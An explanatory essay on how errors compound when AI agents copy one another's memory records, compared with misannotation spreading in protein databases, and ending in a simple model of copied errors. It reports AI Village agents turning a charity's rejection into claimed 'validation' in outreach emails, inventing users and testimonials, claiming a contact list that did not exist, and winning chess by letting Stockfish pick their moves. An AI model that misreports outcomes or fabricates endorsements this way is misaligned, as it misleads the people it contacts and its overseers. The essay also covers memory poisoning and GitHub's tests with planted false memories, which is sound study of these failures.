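# How errors compound when AI agents learn from one another's outputs

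## How agents learn from each other, and why protein databases are a useful comparison

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a programming environment. Many agents keep records between tasks of what they did, what they found out and what they would do differently. Other agents increasingly read those records to avoid repeating the work. But when an agent records something false and nothing outside the group tests it, other agents can copy it, act on it and record it again, until the records appear to confirm one another. Biologists have had a version of this problem for decades. Public protein databases hold far more proteins than anyone can study in a laboratory, so programs label most new entries by copying from similar old ones, which spreads wrong labels along with correct ones.

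A small case from late 2025 shows how an error can compound as agents learn from one another. AI Village is a public experiment in which agents running on different companies' models share a goal and a group chat, and each has its own computer and memory file. That autumn the goal was to reduce global poverty. The agents built a web tool that checks whether someone qualifies for benefits, and they emailed charities about it. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* recounts that one charity answered, Heifer International, and that it declined twice, in separate emails to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an agent running Claude Opus 4.1. The Sonnet agent told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, which made it "social proof". The Opus agent had read its own rejection correctly but adopted the claim anyway. Its memory file held both the rejection and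 the social proof, and over tens of emails the tool came to be described as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally". Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, writes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the agents also wrote the validation into memory as something to include in all future outreach.

An agent reading those records for the first time finds that two colleagues corresponded with Heifer and that both report an endorsement. The reports seem independent, but one is a misreading and the other copies it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* that an agent restating a belief it has retrieved adds agreement without adding independent evidence. Agreement can mislead even when no agent has copied another. A third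 agent, on Claude Sonnet 3.7, independently made up roughly the same story about Heifer as a fourth on Claude Haiku 4.5. Mistakes that several agents tend to make together are called *correlated errors*, and they are a particular worry when the agents run on the same model or closely related ones.

The case is limited evidence, because the same agents also invented users and testimonials for a puzzle game without a colleague's false claim to prompt them. Some of the inflation would probably have happened anyway. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky calls the Village's events existence proofs rather than controlled measurements, and reports that agents from late 2025 were generally more truthful than those from the spring.

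### Three routes from one agent to another

The quickest route is a message that an agent reads while working. In an earlier Village project, an agent running OpenAI's o3 claimed to have a list of 93 contacts for an event, but the list did not exist. Tekofsky reports that every agent came to believe the claim and that the group lost more than eight hours as a result. Such a false message may do no further harm after the task ends, unless somebody writes it down.

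The second route is through a *store*, which is any collection of records that agents write to and later copy from. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of material in stores. A *trajectory* is the record of what an agent did and observed in one task, with the outcome. A *stored rule* is a summary, lesson or skill that an agent has inferred from trajectories and kept for reuse. Inferring a rule adds another chance for error. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule in an IBM system that agents should stop fetching results after a page that wasn't full, which works only if the agent knows how long a full page is.

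Summarising also loses information. A Village agent has to update its memory file after 40 actions, and when the file grows too long, the agent condenses it. Kozobarich observed that agents often catch their own mistakes within a session by checking their action logs. But after several rounds of condensing, a conclusion remains without the doubts that came with it, and the agent starts the next session treating it as settled fact.

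The third route is training data. Developers train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote, which they either find on the web or generate for the purpose. An error learned this way ends up in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so there is no single entry to find and delete. Researchers tend to study errors in weights separately from errors in a store, and *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) treats them as separate lines of work. It also distinguishes memory poisoning, where an attacker plants the false entry, from ordinary contamination like that among the Village agents, whom nobody attacked.

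### A shared memory on the market

In August 2026, the Chinese cloud company Tencent Cloud released Team Memory, a store of this kind with sharing as its selling point. Tencent Cloud's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026) lists four types of content: past conversations, project documents turned into a wiki, a map of the team's code, and "Skills", which the system extracts from successful work, such as a troubleshooting session. Agents from different makers can use all of it, and it remains available when the model changes.

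To deal with wrong entries, Tencent provides a console where people can review an item before they share it, and each item has an owner, a version, a status and a usage history. This is a fair amount of *provenance*, the record of where a claim came from and what supports it, and it would help someone who already suspected an entry find out who had used it. But Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, reviewed the documentation in the week of the launch and found no process for correcting or expiring a fact that other agents had already read and reused, and no way to resolve disagreements between two agents' memories.

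GitHub, the code-hosting company, took another approach for its Copilot agents. Each memory cites the lines of code that support it. Before using a memory, an agent is supposed to check those lines and store a corrected version if they contradict it (GitHub, 2026). Memories expire after 28 days, but an agent that finds one sound and useful can store it again and reset its date, according to GitHub's preview announcement (2026). In March, GitHub turned the system on by default for individual subscribers, who can opt out (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026).

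GitHub tested the design by planting false memories whose citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent code, and reports that the agents caught them in every test case. These memories were rather easy to catch because they contradicted the code. GitHub's own example of a good memory is harder to check. It cites three files that contain the same version number and concludes that the three must always match. An agent can open the files and confirm that they match today, but the claim that they must always match is an inference, which could be wrong even if every citation is accurate.

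### What a protein database contains

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. A database entry contains that string, the organism it came from, the date, who submitted it, and usually an *annotation*, a label describing what the gene or protein does. For an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, the annotation might name the reaction.

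Protein sequences are easy to obtain. A machine reads an organism's DNA, and a program picks out the stretches that look like genes and translates each one into the protein it should produce. One bacterium yields thousands of entries this way without anyone having seen the proteins themselves. Finding out what a single protein does can take weeks or months, because a laboratory has to produce it, purify it, guess which substances it might act on and measure what happens. GenBank, the main American archive of genetic sequences, held more than 2.5 billion sequences by 2022. Goudey, Geard and colleagues write in *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (2022) that growth on this scale has left the databases almost completely reliant on automated labelling.

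The main shortcut is *annotation transfer*, which means copying a label to a new protein from a similar one. A program searches the databases for sequences similar to the new protein's, or compares the new sequence with a statistical profile of a known protein family. If the match is close enough, the program copies the label. The new entry then goes into the database, where later searches can find it and its label can be copied again. Goudey and colleagues call the result a set of feedback loops. Sometimes the new entry records where its label came from, but often a later reader has to work that out.

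The method makes biological sense because proteins with similar sequences usually descend from a common ancestor, and relatives often do the same job. But a few changes where an enzyme binds its target can alter what it acts on, while the rest of the sequence stays nearly the same. The copied label is then a *misannotation*, meaning that it states the wrong function or a more specific function than the evidence supports. The second kind is easy to overlook because the general function may be right. For example, a protein may well belong to a family of sugar-cutting enzymes even though nobody has evidence about which sugar it cuts.

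Four databases matter for what follows, and they differ mostly in who looks at a label before it goes in.

- **GenBank** is an archive. Submitters annotate their own sequences with whatever software they like, and only the submitter can correct an entry. A researcher who spots someone else's mistake can't fix it.
- **GenBank NR** (for "non-redundant") gathers protein sequences from GenBank and several other databases and merges identical ones. Merging removes duplicates and does nothing to check the labels. Many researchers search it by default, so its errors have a large audience.
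- **TrEMBL** is the automatic half of UniProt, the largest general protein resource. Programs derive its entries from the sequence archives and no expert reviews them.
- **Swiss-Prot** is the expert half of UniProt. Curators check entries against the scientific literature and experimental results, and for that reason it is far smaller.

### The comparison, and where it breaks

| Protein database | Agent store | Role |
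|---|---|---|
| Entry with its annotation | Memory record: a trajectory or a stored rule | The thing that others copy |
| Similarity search | Retrieval of records that resemble the current task | Decides which old record shapes the new one |
| Curator | Admission rule | Decides what enters the store |
| Laboratory assay | External check | Tests the claim against something other than the store |

An *admission rule* is the test a claim must pass before it enters a store. Li and colleagues' rule has four possible outcomes: promoting the claim to shared memory, requiring more evidence, keeping the claim private to the agent that made it, or abstaining. An *external check* is a test whose result does not depend on what the agents already believe, such as an experiment, a program run or a primary document. The Heifer emails were a primary document, unlike the agents' notes about them.

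Errors can enter both systems in two ways. A *copied error* occurs when a program copies a label that was already wrong or an agent repeats a colleague's false claim. It is *transitive* if the source had also copied it. A *fresh error* occurs when the source is right but the copying introduces a mistake, as when a program copies a correct label to a protein that doesn't share the function. The Sonnet agent made a fresh error when it turned a plain rejection into a validation, and the Opus agent then copied it. Cleaning up old entries reduces copied errors but not fresh ones, because a correct entry can still be applied to the wrong case.

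Protein databases are a useful comparison mainly because researchers have checked their labels against experimental results and counted the mistakes, which hardly anyone has done for agent stores in everyday use. How much we can learn about agents from those counts depends on several differences between the databases and agent stores, which don't all have the same effect.

A wrong label in TrEMBL sits there until a search turns it up, but agents act on what they read, so a wrong rule changes what the next agent does. That agent's trajectory then goes into the store too. Wang and colleagues point out that a later agent drawing lessons from that trajectory may arrive at the same wrong rule again, even after somebody has deleted the original. Protein databases have nothing quite like this, because copying a label creates no new observations of the protein. However, a wrong rule can make a task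 fail visibly, which a wrong label almost never does.

Agents can also think about what they retrieve, whereas a transfer program only applies a similarity cutoff and any other rules its designers wrote. An agent could notice that a charity that has declined twice is an odd reference. The Opus agent had both facts and didn't notice, so this is a possible safeguard but not a reliable one.

Checks often take much less time and effort for agents, and this is probably the most important difference. GitHub found that verifying a memory took a few simple read operations and no significant time, whereas an assay takes weeks. Checking is this easy for code and for anything that can be compared with a document, but less so for a claim about what persuades donors. The agent also has to choose a check that actually tests the claim. Kozobarich describes Village agents who hallucinated a document and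 spent a day looking for it. When humans told them that it did not exist, the agents trusted their logs instead, though the logs were evidence only that they had searched.

Agents produce outputs so quickly that a mistake that would take years to pass through several generations of database entries could pass through as many generations of agent outputs in an afternoon. The IBM system that Jayaram and colleagues describe drew 290 lessons from 147 practice tasks for one model, and the Claude agents in the Village tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks.

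Finally, a protein label only makes a claim about the world, so a wrong label is a *factual error*. Agents also pass on ways of behaving. In the Village, once one agent announced that it was wrapping up for the day, others followed. Agents can therefore also pass on a *normative error*, which is a wrong standard of conduct, such as treating cheating as acceptable. Tekofsky reports that in the Village's chess tournament the only checkmates came from agents that let Stockfish, a chess program, choose their moves. If one of them had stored the lesson "use Stockfish to win", the lesson would be true, and an agent that tested it would find that it works.

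## How often copied labels in protein databases are wrong

Wrong labels in protein databases are hard to count because nobody knows what most of the proteins do. Some researchers have therefore checked only enzymes that are already well understood from laboratory experiments. Others have tested a sample of proteins themselves or estimated the error rate statistically. Their results range from almost zero to about 90%, partly because they studied different proteins and databases and defined errors differently.

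### Thirty-seven well-studied families

In *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (2009), Schnoes, Brown and colleagues studied 37 families of enzymes from six superfamilies. Experiments had already established how these enzymes work. A *family* here is a group of related proteins that carry out the same reaction by the same mechanism. A *superfamily* is a larger group of families that share an ancestor and some basic chemistry but carry out different reactions.

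In February 2006 they downloaded GenBank NR, TrEMBL, Swiss-Prot and KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways, and collected the entries whose labels named one of the 37 functions. They dropped fragments, and also labels such as "-like" or "similar to", which don't commit to a function. They kept labels containing "putative" or "probable" but ignored the qualifier, because nobody had defined how much doubt these words express. That left 7,255 sequences, and each had to pass four tests in turn:

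1. It matches the statistical profile of the right superfamily.
2. It matches the profile of the particular family named in its label.
3. It has the amino acids that the reaction is known to need, or plausible substitutes for them.
4. It scores at least as well against the family's profile as the lowest-scoring genuine member does.

A sequence that failed any of the tests counted as misannotated. In NR, TrEMBL and KEGG, which rely mostly on automatic labelling, the average error rate for a superfamily ranged from 5% to 63%. Error rates for single families varied even more. In the enolase superfamily, none of the NR labels for one family were wrong, compared with 90% for another. Ten of the 37 families had error rates above 80% in at least one database.

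The automatic databases mostly had similar error rates, averaging 24%, 22% and 22% for the enolases. This similarity adds little evidence, because many of their entries are the same sequences with the same labels.

Swiss-Prot, which is curated, did far better. Its error rate was close to 0% for most families, but quite high for a few. One wrong entry labeled a soybean protein as the enzyme glyoxalase I. A published experiment had already shown that the protein was a glutathione transferase and that a different soybean gene was the real glyoxalase I, so someone who read that paper could have caught the error.

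The four tests are computational, so they could fail proteins that are labelled correctly. Schnoes and colleagues searched the literature on 1,155 sequences that had failed and found experiments contradicting the result for only six. That is limited support for the tests, because most of those proteins had probably never been studied in a laboratory. Better evidence came from 27 proteins that other scientists characterised after the initial analysis. The tests had classified 26 of them correctly. Looser cut-offs in the fourth test lowered the error rates somewhat, but most of the sequences that had failed still failed.

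### Labels that claim more than the evidence supports

In NR, 85% of the errors were *overpredictions*, meaning labels more specific than the evidence supported. These proteins belonged to the right superfamily but either didn't match the profile of the family named in the label or matched it too weakly. In the other 15%, the protein did not belong to the superfamily or lacked an amino acid required for the reaction.

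One overprediction was a protein labelled "mandelate racemase", an enzyme in the enolase superfamily. Its sequence did not match the profile for mandelate racemases, but it matched the profile for a sister family, the fuconate dehydratases, well enough to pass the strict cut-off. It also had all the amino acids that fuconate dehydratases need. Schnoes and colleagues concluded that it is probably a fuconate dehydratase. They searched NR for similar sequences and found 11 more that matched it extremely closely and had the same wrong label, which they took as a likely case of one error spreading.

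Schnoes and colleagues also found the label "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme", which seems to describe one enzyme that carries out two reactions, but no such enzyme exists in this superfamily. The phrase is the name of an entry in Pfam, a database of the building blocks (*domains*) that proteins share, and the entry covers proteins with many different functions. Somebody presumably meant to record that a protein contains this domain, but the label left out the word "domain" and the source of the phrase. Condensing the AI Village memory files removed doubts in much the same way. Schnoes and colleagues excluded these labels from their error rates because the labels didn't fit the four-step test.

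They advised labeling a protein only as precisely as the evidence allows, and stopping at the superfamily if necessary. The drawback is that many proteins would then have only a general label, and somebody trying to work out what a bacterium can live on needs to know which sugar an enzyme acts on.

### Whether the errors spread by copying

Schnoes and colleagues found almost no errors among the NR sequences submitted in 1993, but about 40% of the 2005 submissions for the 37 families were mislabeled. The enormous growth in submissions over those years can't explain why a larger share of them had wrong labels.

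Schnoes and colleagues also drew a network in which lines connect similar sequences, and tracked its growth year by year. Repeatedly, a single protein with a wrong label appeared early on, and similar proteins with the same wrong label appeared near it in later years. Copying would produce this pattern, but they offered it only as "a possible interpretation" because the NR database doesn't record how each protein got its label.

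Similar proteins could also end up with the same wrong label without any copying between their entries. If many laboratories use similar software that mislabels a certain kind of protein, each laboratory would make the same error independently. The rising trend could also reflect a change in who submitted entries. Early submissions may have come mostly from scientists who had studied the gene they were submitting, and later ones from whole-genome sequencing projects whose researchers knew little about any single gene.

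Software sometimes makes the same error repeatedly, so database entries can share an error without any copying. Selenoproteins contain an unusual amino acid, selenocysteine, and the three DNA letters that encode it normally mean "stop". A program without a special routine for them tends to end the protein too early. *Overcoming the widespread flaws in the annotation of vertebrate selenoprotein genes* reports that 84% of these genes are misannotated in GenBank, where submitters use many different programs that lack such a routine. The figure is 17% in RefSeq, a reference collection that the American sequence centre NCBI annotates itself.

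Copying still probably explains a good part of the errors Schnoes and colleagues found, since annotation transfer was the usual method. But their error rates combine copied and new errors, and nothing in NR distinguishes them.

### One enzyme class, tested in the laboratory

Rembeza and Engqvist (2021), in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, checked labels with laboratory experiments. They chose one class of enzymes from BRENDA, a database that links enzymes to biochemical data and imports its predicted labels from UniProt. Biologists classify enzymes by *EC number*, a four-part code in which each part describes the reaction more specifically. The chosen class, EC 1.1.3.15, contains enzymes that use oxygen to oxidise small acids such as lactate.

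In 2017, BRENDA listed 1,058 distinct sequences in the class, but only 17 had support from experiments or curators. Of those 17, 14 came from eukaryotes (the group that includes plants and animals), while over 90% of the class came from bacteria. Most of the labels had therefore been copied between distantly related organisms. All known members of the class share a particular protein domain, but only about 22% of the listed sequences had it.

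Rembeza and Engqvist chose 122 sequences that represented the variety in the class and tried to produce the proteins in *E. coli*. They got 65 in soluble form and tested each on six acids. Of the 24 proteins with the expected domain, 14 worked and 10 showed no activity, though some of the 10 may have folded badly. None of the 41 proteins without the domain behaved like a normal member of the class. Six oxidised just one of the acids, whereas known members oxidise many. The others showed no activity or no consistent pattern. Further tests confirmed four other activities among the proteins with wrong labels.

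Because 78% of the listed sequences lack the domain, they inferred that at least that share of the class was misannotated. This inference extends the result for 41 tested proteins to several hundred untested ones, which seems reasonable because the 41 came from every major group of sequences without the domain. The true figure could be higher, as some sequences with the domain also show features of other enzyme classes.

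The estimate had risen to 87% by the 2019 version of BRENDA. The class had grown a lot, but the number of sequences with the expected domain had fallen by 11. One group without that domain had grown from 24 sequences to 220. The evidence that labels were copied is somewhat stronger here than in NR, because the new entries resemble old entries that laboratory work had shown to be wrong.

Rembeza and Engqvist could only speculate about how the errors began. When biochemists first discovered one of the enzymes, they wrongly described it as an oxidase, and databases may have copied the mistake to similar proteins. Another group of errors may go back to an *E. coli* protein that researchers once mistook for a member of a different class, EC 1.1.3.1, which was later merged into this one.

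*Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* (Ayres, Munsamy and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a model trained to place proteins with similar functions close together, so that a new protein can take its label from its nearest neighbours. For the same class, the model gave some other label to 86% of the 2017 sequences and 90% of the 2019 ones. This is much weaker evidence than the experiments, because the study included no laboratory tests and the model had learned from Swiss-Prot labels. It also leaves open what the proteins do. HiFi-NN labelled 378 of them as D-lactate dehydrogenases, while two older programs, eggNOG and HAMAP, gave that label to 69 and to none, respectively.

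### Estimating errors without testing the proteins

Laboratory work on this scale is possible for one class but not for a whole database. In *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007) found a way to estimate errors without knowing which labels were wrong. They used labels from the Gene Ontology (GO), a standard vocabulary for describing what proteins do. Human curators had assigned the labels, and each label had a code for the kind of evidence behind it. Some labels were based on similarity to another protein, and others on experiments, published statements or other grounds.

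Jones and colleagues searched for pairs of similar proteins and measured how well their labels agreed. If the second protein in a pair has *n*ₐ labels and the first protein shares *n*ₘ of them, the agreement is

P = *n*ₘ / *n*ₐ

Two similar proteins can disagree because they really do different things or because somebody made a mistake. To separate the two, Jones and colleagues added mistakes of their own. They corrupted 2% of the second proteins' labels at random, then 4%, and so on up to 40%, with 100 repetitions at each level. Agreement fell in an almost perfectly straight line,

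P = B + mX

where X is the share of labels they corrupted, B is the agreement before they corrupted any, and m is the slope, which is negative. Now suppose that we know M, the agreement that the pairs would reach if the labels contained no mistakes at all. We can then extend the line backwards until it reaches M, and the distance tells us how many mistakes were there to begin with:

E = (M − B) / |m|

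The estimated error rate is (M − B) / |m|. For labels not based on similarity, B averaged 0.758 and m averaged −0.706, so the error rate was about 18% with M at 0.882 and 13% with a second estimate of M, 0.851. For labels based on similarity, B was 0.305, m was −0.282 and M was about 0.442, which gives an error rate of 49%. Across all the curated labels, the estimate was 28% to 30%.

Both estimates depend on M, which nobody can observe. For the first, Jones and colleagues made the generous assumption that any two proteins sharing at least one label would agree completely if there were no errors. For the second, they assumed that Swiss-Prot's GO labels contain no errors, although they didn't believe this. The estimates also changed with how similar two proteins had to be to count as a pair. I would therefore not put much weight on the exact figure of 49%, but the gap between 49% and 13–18%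 is large and more useful. Curators had assigned these labels, so having a human in the loop was evidently not enough to make copying safe. Like Schnoes and colleagues, Jones and colleagues couldn't trace individual labels to their sources, so they couldn't say how many of the errors came from a source that was already wrong.

A simpler approach is to measure how similar each labelled protein is to the nearest tested one. The usual measure is *percent identity*, the share of positions at which two aligned sequences have the same amino acid. Rembeza and Engqvist found that almost 18% of the sequences in BRENDA had less than 25% identity to any tested or curated enzyme in their own class. Goudey and colleagues extended the analysis to 10.6 million bacterial records in GenBank. They used a more sensitive comparison and a threshold of 35%, and found that 19%, about two million, fell below it.

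These two million labels have weak support, but they aren't all wrong. Distant relatives sometimes keep the same function, and unrelated proteins can evolve to carry out the same reaction. A closer relative may also have been studied in a laboratory without the databases recording it. Price and Arkin (2024), in *Interactive tools for functional annotation of bacterial genomes*, looked at 32 papers from 2016 that made claims about a protein's function. More than seven years later, curated databases listed the proteins from only half of those papers as characterised. Goudey and colleagues therefore call the records candidates for re-annotation. Labels that pass the threshold can also be wrong, since enzymes with much more than 35% identity can act on different substances.

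### What newer annotation programs do

Machine-learning programs now predict functions directly from sequences rather than simply copying labels. In 2023, the developers of one such program, DeepECTransformer, used it to assign complete EC numbers to more than 450 *E. coli* proteins of unknown function. In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025) checked 453 of these predictions by hand, using published experiments, databases and the position of each gene in the genome.

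| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already had the function | 136 |
| Correct, but vaguer than UniProt's label | 27 |
| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Contradicted by published evidence | 119 |
| Same label repeated on many proteins, inconsistent with the evidence | 126 |

About 37% of the predictions were right and 54% conflicted with the evidence. The correct ones are less impressive than they look because in 121 cases UniProt already listed the same EC number, and most of those labels were in the version the developers took their training data from.

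The repeated labels are a different kind of error from the mandelate racemase labels. The program labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, a common type of bacterial sensor, although none resembles any known histidine kinase. de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suspect that when a sequence provides little information, the program assigns labels that were frequent in its training data. An ordinary similarity search would have found no match and left these proteins unlabelled. Other predictions made no sense for the organism. For example, the program labelled one protein as a mycothiol synthase, but *E. coli* does not make mycothiol.

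The developers had tested three of their predictions in the laboratory, and all three proteins showed the predicted activity. Yet de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues accepted only one of the three labels. One they did not accept was for a protein called YciO. Its measured activity was more than 10,000 times weaker than that of the enzyme known to do the job in *E. coli*, and experiments in living cells had shown that YciO does not do that job. Proteins related to an enzyme often keep a trace of its activity. The laboratory experiment was an external check, but it tested whether the protein *can* carry out the reaction, and the label is a claim about its function in the cell.

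The 54% figure is for proteins on which earlier methods had failed, so it is not the program's general error rate. It does suggest that such programs are least accurate on the proteins for which biologists most need them.

General-purpose language models can annotate enzymes too, but they depend heavily on what they retrieve. In *Knowledge before Reasoning*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked five of them to classify 1,349 enzymes. Without access to similar proteins, no model got the full EC number right more than 16% of the time. With the labels of similar proteins, they reached 70% to 76%, about the same as a simple vote among those labels. The models did much better than the vote on 148 enzymes whose earlier labels had been corrected by experiments, where the labels of similar proteins tend to mislead, but did worse by as much on enzymes with several functions. This is some evidence that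 a model that can weigh conflicting records will catch errors that plain copying would pass on.

How developers prepare the training data probably matters too. In *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation*, Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko (2026) trained a small language model to write descriptions in the style of Swiss-Prot. They removed proteins described as uncharacterised or of unknown function, because such examples "teach the model to produce evasive annotations". This also removed examples of when to admit ignorance, which is unlikely to reduce overprediction. They chose Swiss-Prot to avoid automatically copied labels, but according to Price and Arkin, most Swiss-Prot labels are also based on similarity.

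### Why there is no single error rate

Neither 40% nor 78% can be taken as the error rate of protein databases as a whole. Schnoes and colleagues chose superfamilies in which similar proteins carry out different reactions, which is where annotation transfer is most error-prone, and they warned against applying their figures to whole databases. Their data are also twenty years old. The class that Rembeza and Engqvist tested is unusual even within BRENDA, since 79% of its sequences had less than 25% identity to a tested or curated member, compared with about 18% across the whole database.

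The measured error rate also depends heavily on what counts as an error. Price and Arkin tested four automatic methods on 186 bacterial proteins whose function they could infer from what happened when the gene was broken. The methods were right 50% to 69% of the time when vague or missing labels counted as errors, and 64% to 88% of the time when such labels were left out. The cautious labels that Schnoes and colleagues recommend would count as errors in the first calculation and be excluded from the second. Jones and colleagues cite a 2005 estimate that 33% to 43% of Swiss-Prot annotations contain errors, while Schnoes and colleagues found rates near zero for most families. But the 2005 estimate covered five types of annotation, and Schnoes and colleagues checked only whether an enzyme carries out the reaction in its label.

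*Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc* (2026), by Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues, covers a more recent and more ordinary sample of ten bacterial genomes. Curators started from RefSeq's automatic labels and changed the stated function of about 13% of the proteins (range 5.3% to 22.7%). This isn't quite an error rate either, because some of the changes replaced "hypothetical protein" with a function or made a correct but general label more precise. On the other hand, the curators relied mainly on published experiments, so they would have missed most errors in proteins that nobody had studied.

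The similarity between two proteins is a better guide to whether a copied label is right than any overall average. When Price and Arkin copied labels from the closest match in Swiss-Prot, 85% were right if the proteins were 50% to 80% identical, but only 61% if they were less than 50% identical. At 80% identity or more, 46 of 47 were right. The exception was a protein that helps a bacterium take in the sugar fucose. Its copied label was wrong because its close relative in Swiss-Prot was already mislabeled with other sugars. The relative's label probably came from *E. coli* proteins that were less than half identical to it.

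## A model of how copied errors build up

Price and Arkin's fucose example shows a wrong label passing from one protein to another, but an error count taken at one moment doesn't show how far such copying can go. To study this, Gilks, Audit and colleagues (2005), in *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases*, extended a probabilistic model they had first published in 2002 to describe chains of misannotation. According to Muralidharan, Fox and Pop (2024), in *The impact of transitive annotation on the training of taxonomic classifiers*, the 2002 version assumed that each new sequence takes the label of the most similar sequence in the database. Gilks and colleagues concluded that repeated copying steadily lowers the quality of a database. In 2005 they applied the theory to databases with a hierarchical structure and compared quality across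 the levels.

A chain of copied errors in a real database can start with a single wrong entry. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* (2007) describes a statistical method whose result for one protein, a glutamate dehydrogenase, differed from the label in Swiss-Prot. The method assigned the protein to a neighbouring enzyme class with a probability of 1, mainly because it closely resembled another protein in that class. But the publication behind the second protein's label showed that the label was wrong and that the second protein belonged in the class Swiss-Prot had given the first. The first protein's label was apparently right, and an automatic update would have replaced it with a copied error. The probability of 1 did not account for this kind of error, because the method assumed that the database labels were correct.

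Pop, Attwood and colleagues (2025) report in *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* that, beyond a few early studies, hardly anyone has examined these chains mathematically or by experiment. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) lists a verifiable model of how agents' errors accumulate over long tasks among the things researchers still have to establish.

### Copying from a store at random

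A model with four quantities is enough to show the main effect. It is an illustration, not the model that Gilks and colleagues used.

Suppose a store grows by one entry at a time. A share *q* of the new entries gets an external check, and these are wrong at a small rate *e*. Each of the others copies an existing entry chosen at random. If the source is wrong, so is the copy. If the source is right, the copying introduces a fresh error with probability *f*. When a share *x* of the store is wrong, the next entry is wrong with probability

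qe + (1 − q)(x + (1 − x)f)

The wrong share rises as long as this probability is greater than *x*, and falls when it is smaller. It settles where the two are equal, at a long-run level L:

L = (qe + (1 − q)f) / (q + (1 − q)f)

The table uses *e* = 1% and *f* = 5%, which are round numbers, not measurements. The figures for 100-fold growth assume the store started with only correct entries.

| New entries checked (q) | Wrong share after 100-fold growth | Long-run wrong share (L) | Growth that halves the gap to L |
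|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 6% | 4-fold |
| 10% | 15% | 32% | 119-fold |
| 1% | 20% | 83% | about 115,000-fold |
| 0% | 21% | 100% | about 1,000,000-fold |

A 5% chance of error per copy can leave a third of the store wrong because the copies form chains. At *q* = 10%, an entry is eventually nine copies away, on average, from one that somebody checked, and a correct label survives nine copies only 63% of the time. Goudey and colleagues note that uncertainty also compounds at each step in real databases. Many annotation programs calculate a confidence score for each label, but the databases rarely keep the score, so the next program to copy the label can't use it.

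The long-run error level depends mostly on how *q* compares with *f*. If both are 5%, about half the store ends up wrong. At *q* = 10%, lowering *f* to 1% would reduce the long-run level from 32% to 9%, and raising it to 20% would increase the level to 65%. The first errors in a clean store are nearly all fresh, but at the 32% level about nine in ten wrong new entries contain an error copied from an existing entry. A better copying method introduced at that point would prevent few of the immediate errors, although it would still lower the level in the long run.

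A 2017 count cited by Pop and colleagues gives a rough idea of *q* in practice. Only about 7,000 of 214,000 enzyme labels in UniProt, or about 3%, rested on experiments. If the same share held for new entries, and *f* were 5%, the long-run error level would be around 60%. The value of *f* is a guess and varies enormously with how similar the two proteins are, so this is not a forecast for UniProt. Pop and colleagues think that database errors have done computational biology only limited harm so far, partly because careful analysis and follow-up experiments catch the ones that matter. They add that such experiments are expensive and that few people have tried to measure the errors systematically.

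### Why the damage appears late

The long-run level may also be a long way off. A new entry can change the wrong share only a little when the store is already large. If N is the number of entries, each new one moves *x* on average by

(q + (1 − q)f)(L − x) / N

The gap between *x* and L therefore shrinks in proportion to N to the power −(q + (1 − q)f). At *q* = 10% the exponent is −0.145, so each halving of the gap requires the store to grow about 119-fold.

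Chains of copies also lengthen slowly as a store grows. In a store that grows a thousandfold with no checks, the average entry is only about seven copies away from an original, and 29% of the store is wrong. With enough growth, the whole store would become wrong, but few real stores will grow that much.

This makes it hard to judge a store by auditing it. After tenfold growth from a clean start, a store with 10% of its new entries checked would be 9% wrong, and one with no checks would be 11% wrong. An auditor who sampled a few hundred entries from each could easily miss the difference, although the first store's error rate will eventually approach 32% and the second's 100%. Measuring what share of recent entries had an external check and how often copying goes wrong would be more informative.

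Growth here is relative to the starting size, regardless of how long it takes. GenBank took decades to become enormous, but a busy group of agents could expand a store from ten records to a thousand, a hundredfold increase, in a few days.

### Going back over old entries

Suppose now that for every new entry somebody also re-checks *c* old ones, chosen at random, and fixes any that are wrong. This adds *c* to the denominator:

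L = (qe + (1 − q)f) / (q + (1 − q)f + c)

With *q* = 10% and *c* = 0.1, or one re-check for every ten new entries, the long-run level falls from 32% to about 19%. The store also approaches that level faster, since the gap now halves each time the store grows 17-fold. Using the same effort to check another 10% of new entries instead would bring the level slightly lower, to 17.5%, because it also prevents some new errors.

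Re-checking is more worthwhile if curators have some idea which entries are likely to be wrong. If the entries they pick are twice as likely to be wrong as the average entry, the error level drops to about 13%. One clue that an entry may be wrong is that it is only weakly similar to any protein with experimental support, which Goudey and colleagues used to find candidates for re-annotation. All these figures assume that each fix corrects one entry and leaves its copies unchanged.

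Early mistakes also produce more wrong entries than late ones, because they have had more time to be copied. In a store of 100,000 entries with *q* at 10%, an error in entry 1,000 would account for about 63 wrong entries on average, including itself, compared with about two for an error in entry 50,000.

### When a claim spreads faster than the store grows

Those 63 entries are 0.063% of a store of 100,000, a smaller share than the original error's 0.1% (one entry in 1,000). Under random copying, no single false claim can be expected to take over. The total rises only because new errors keep arriving and copying never removes them.

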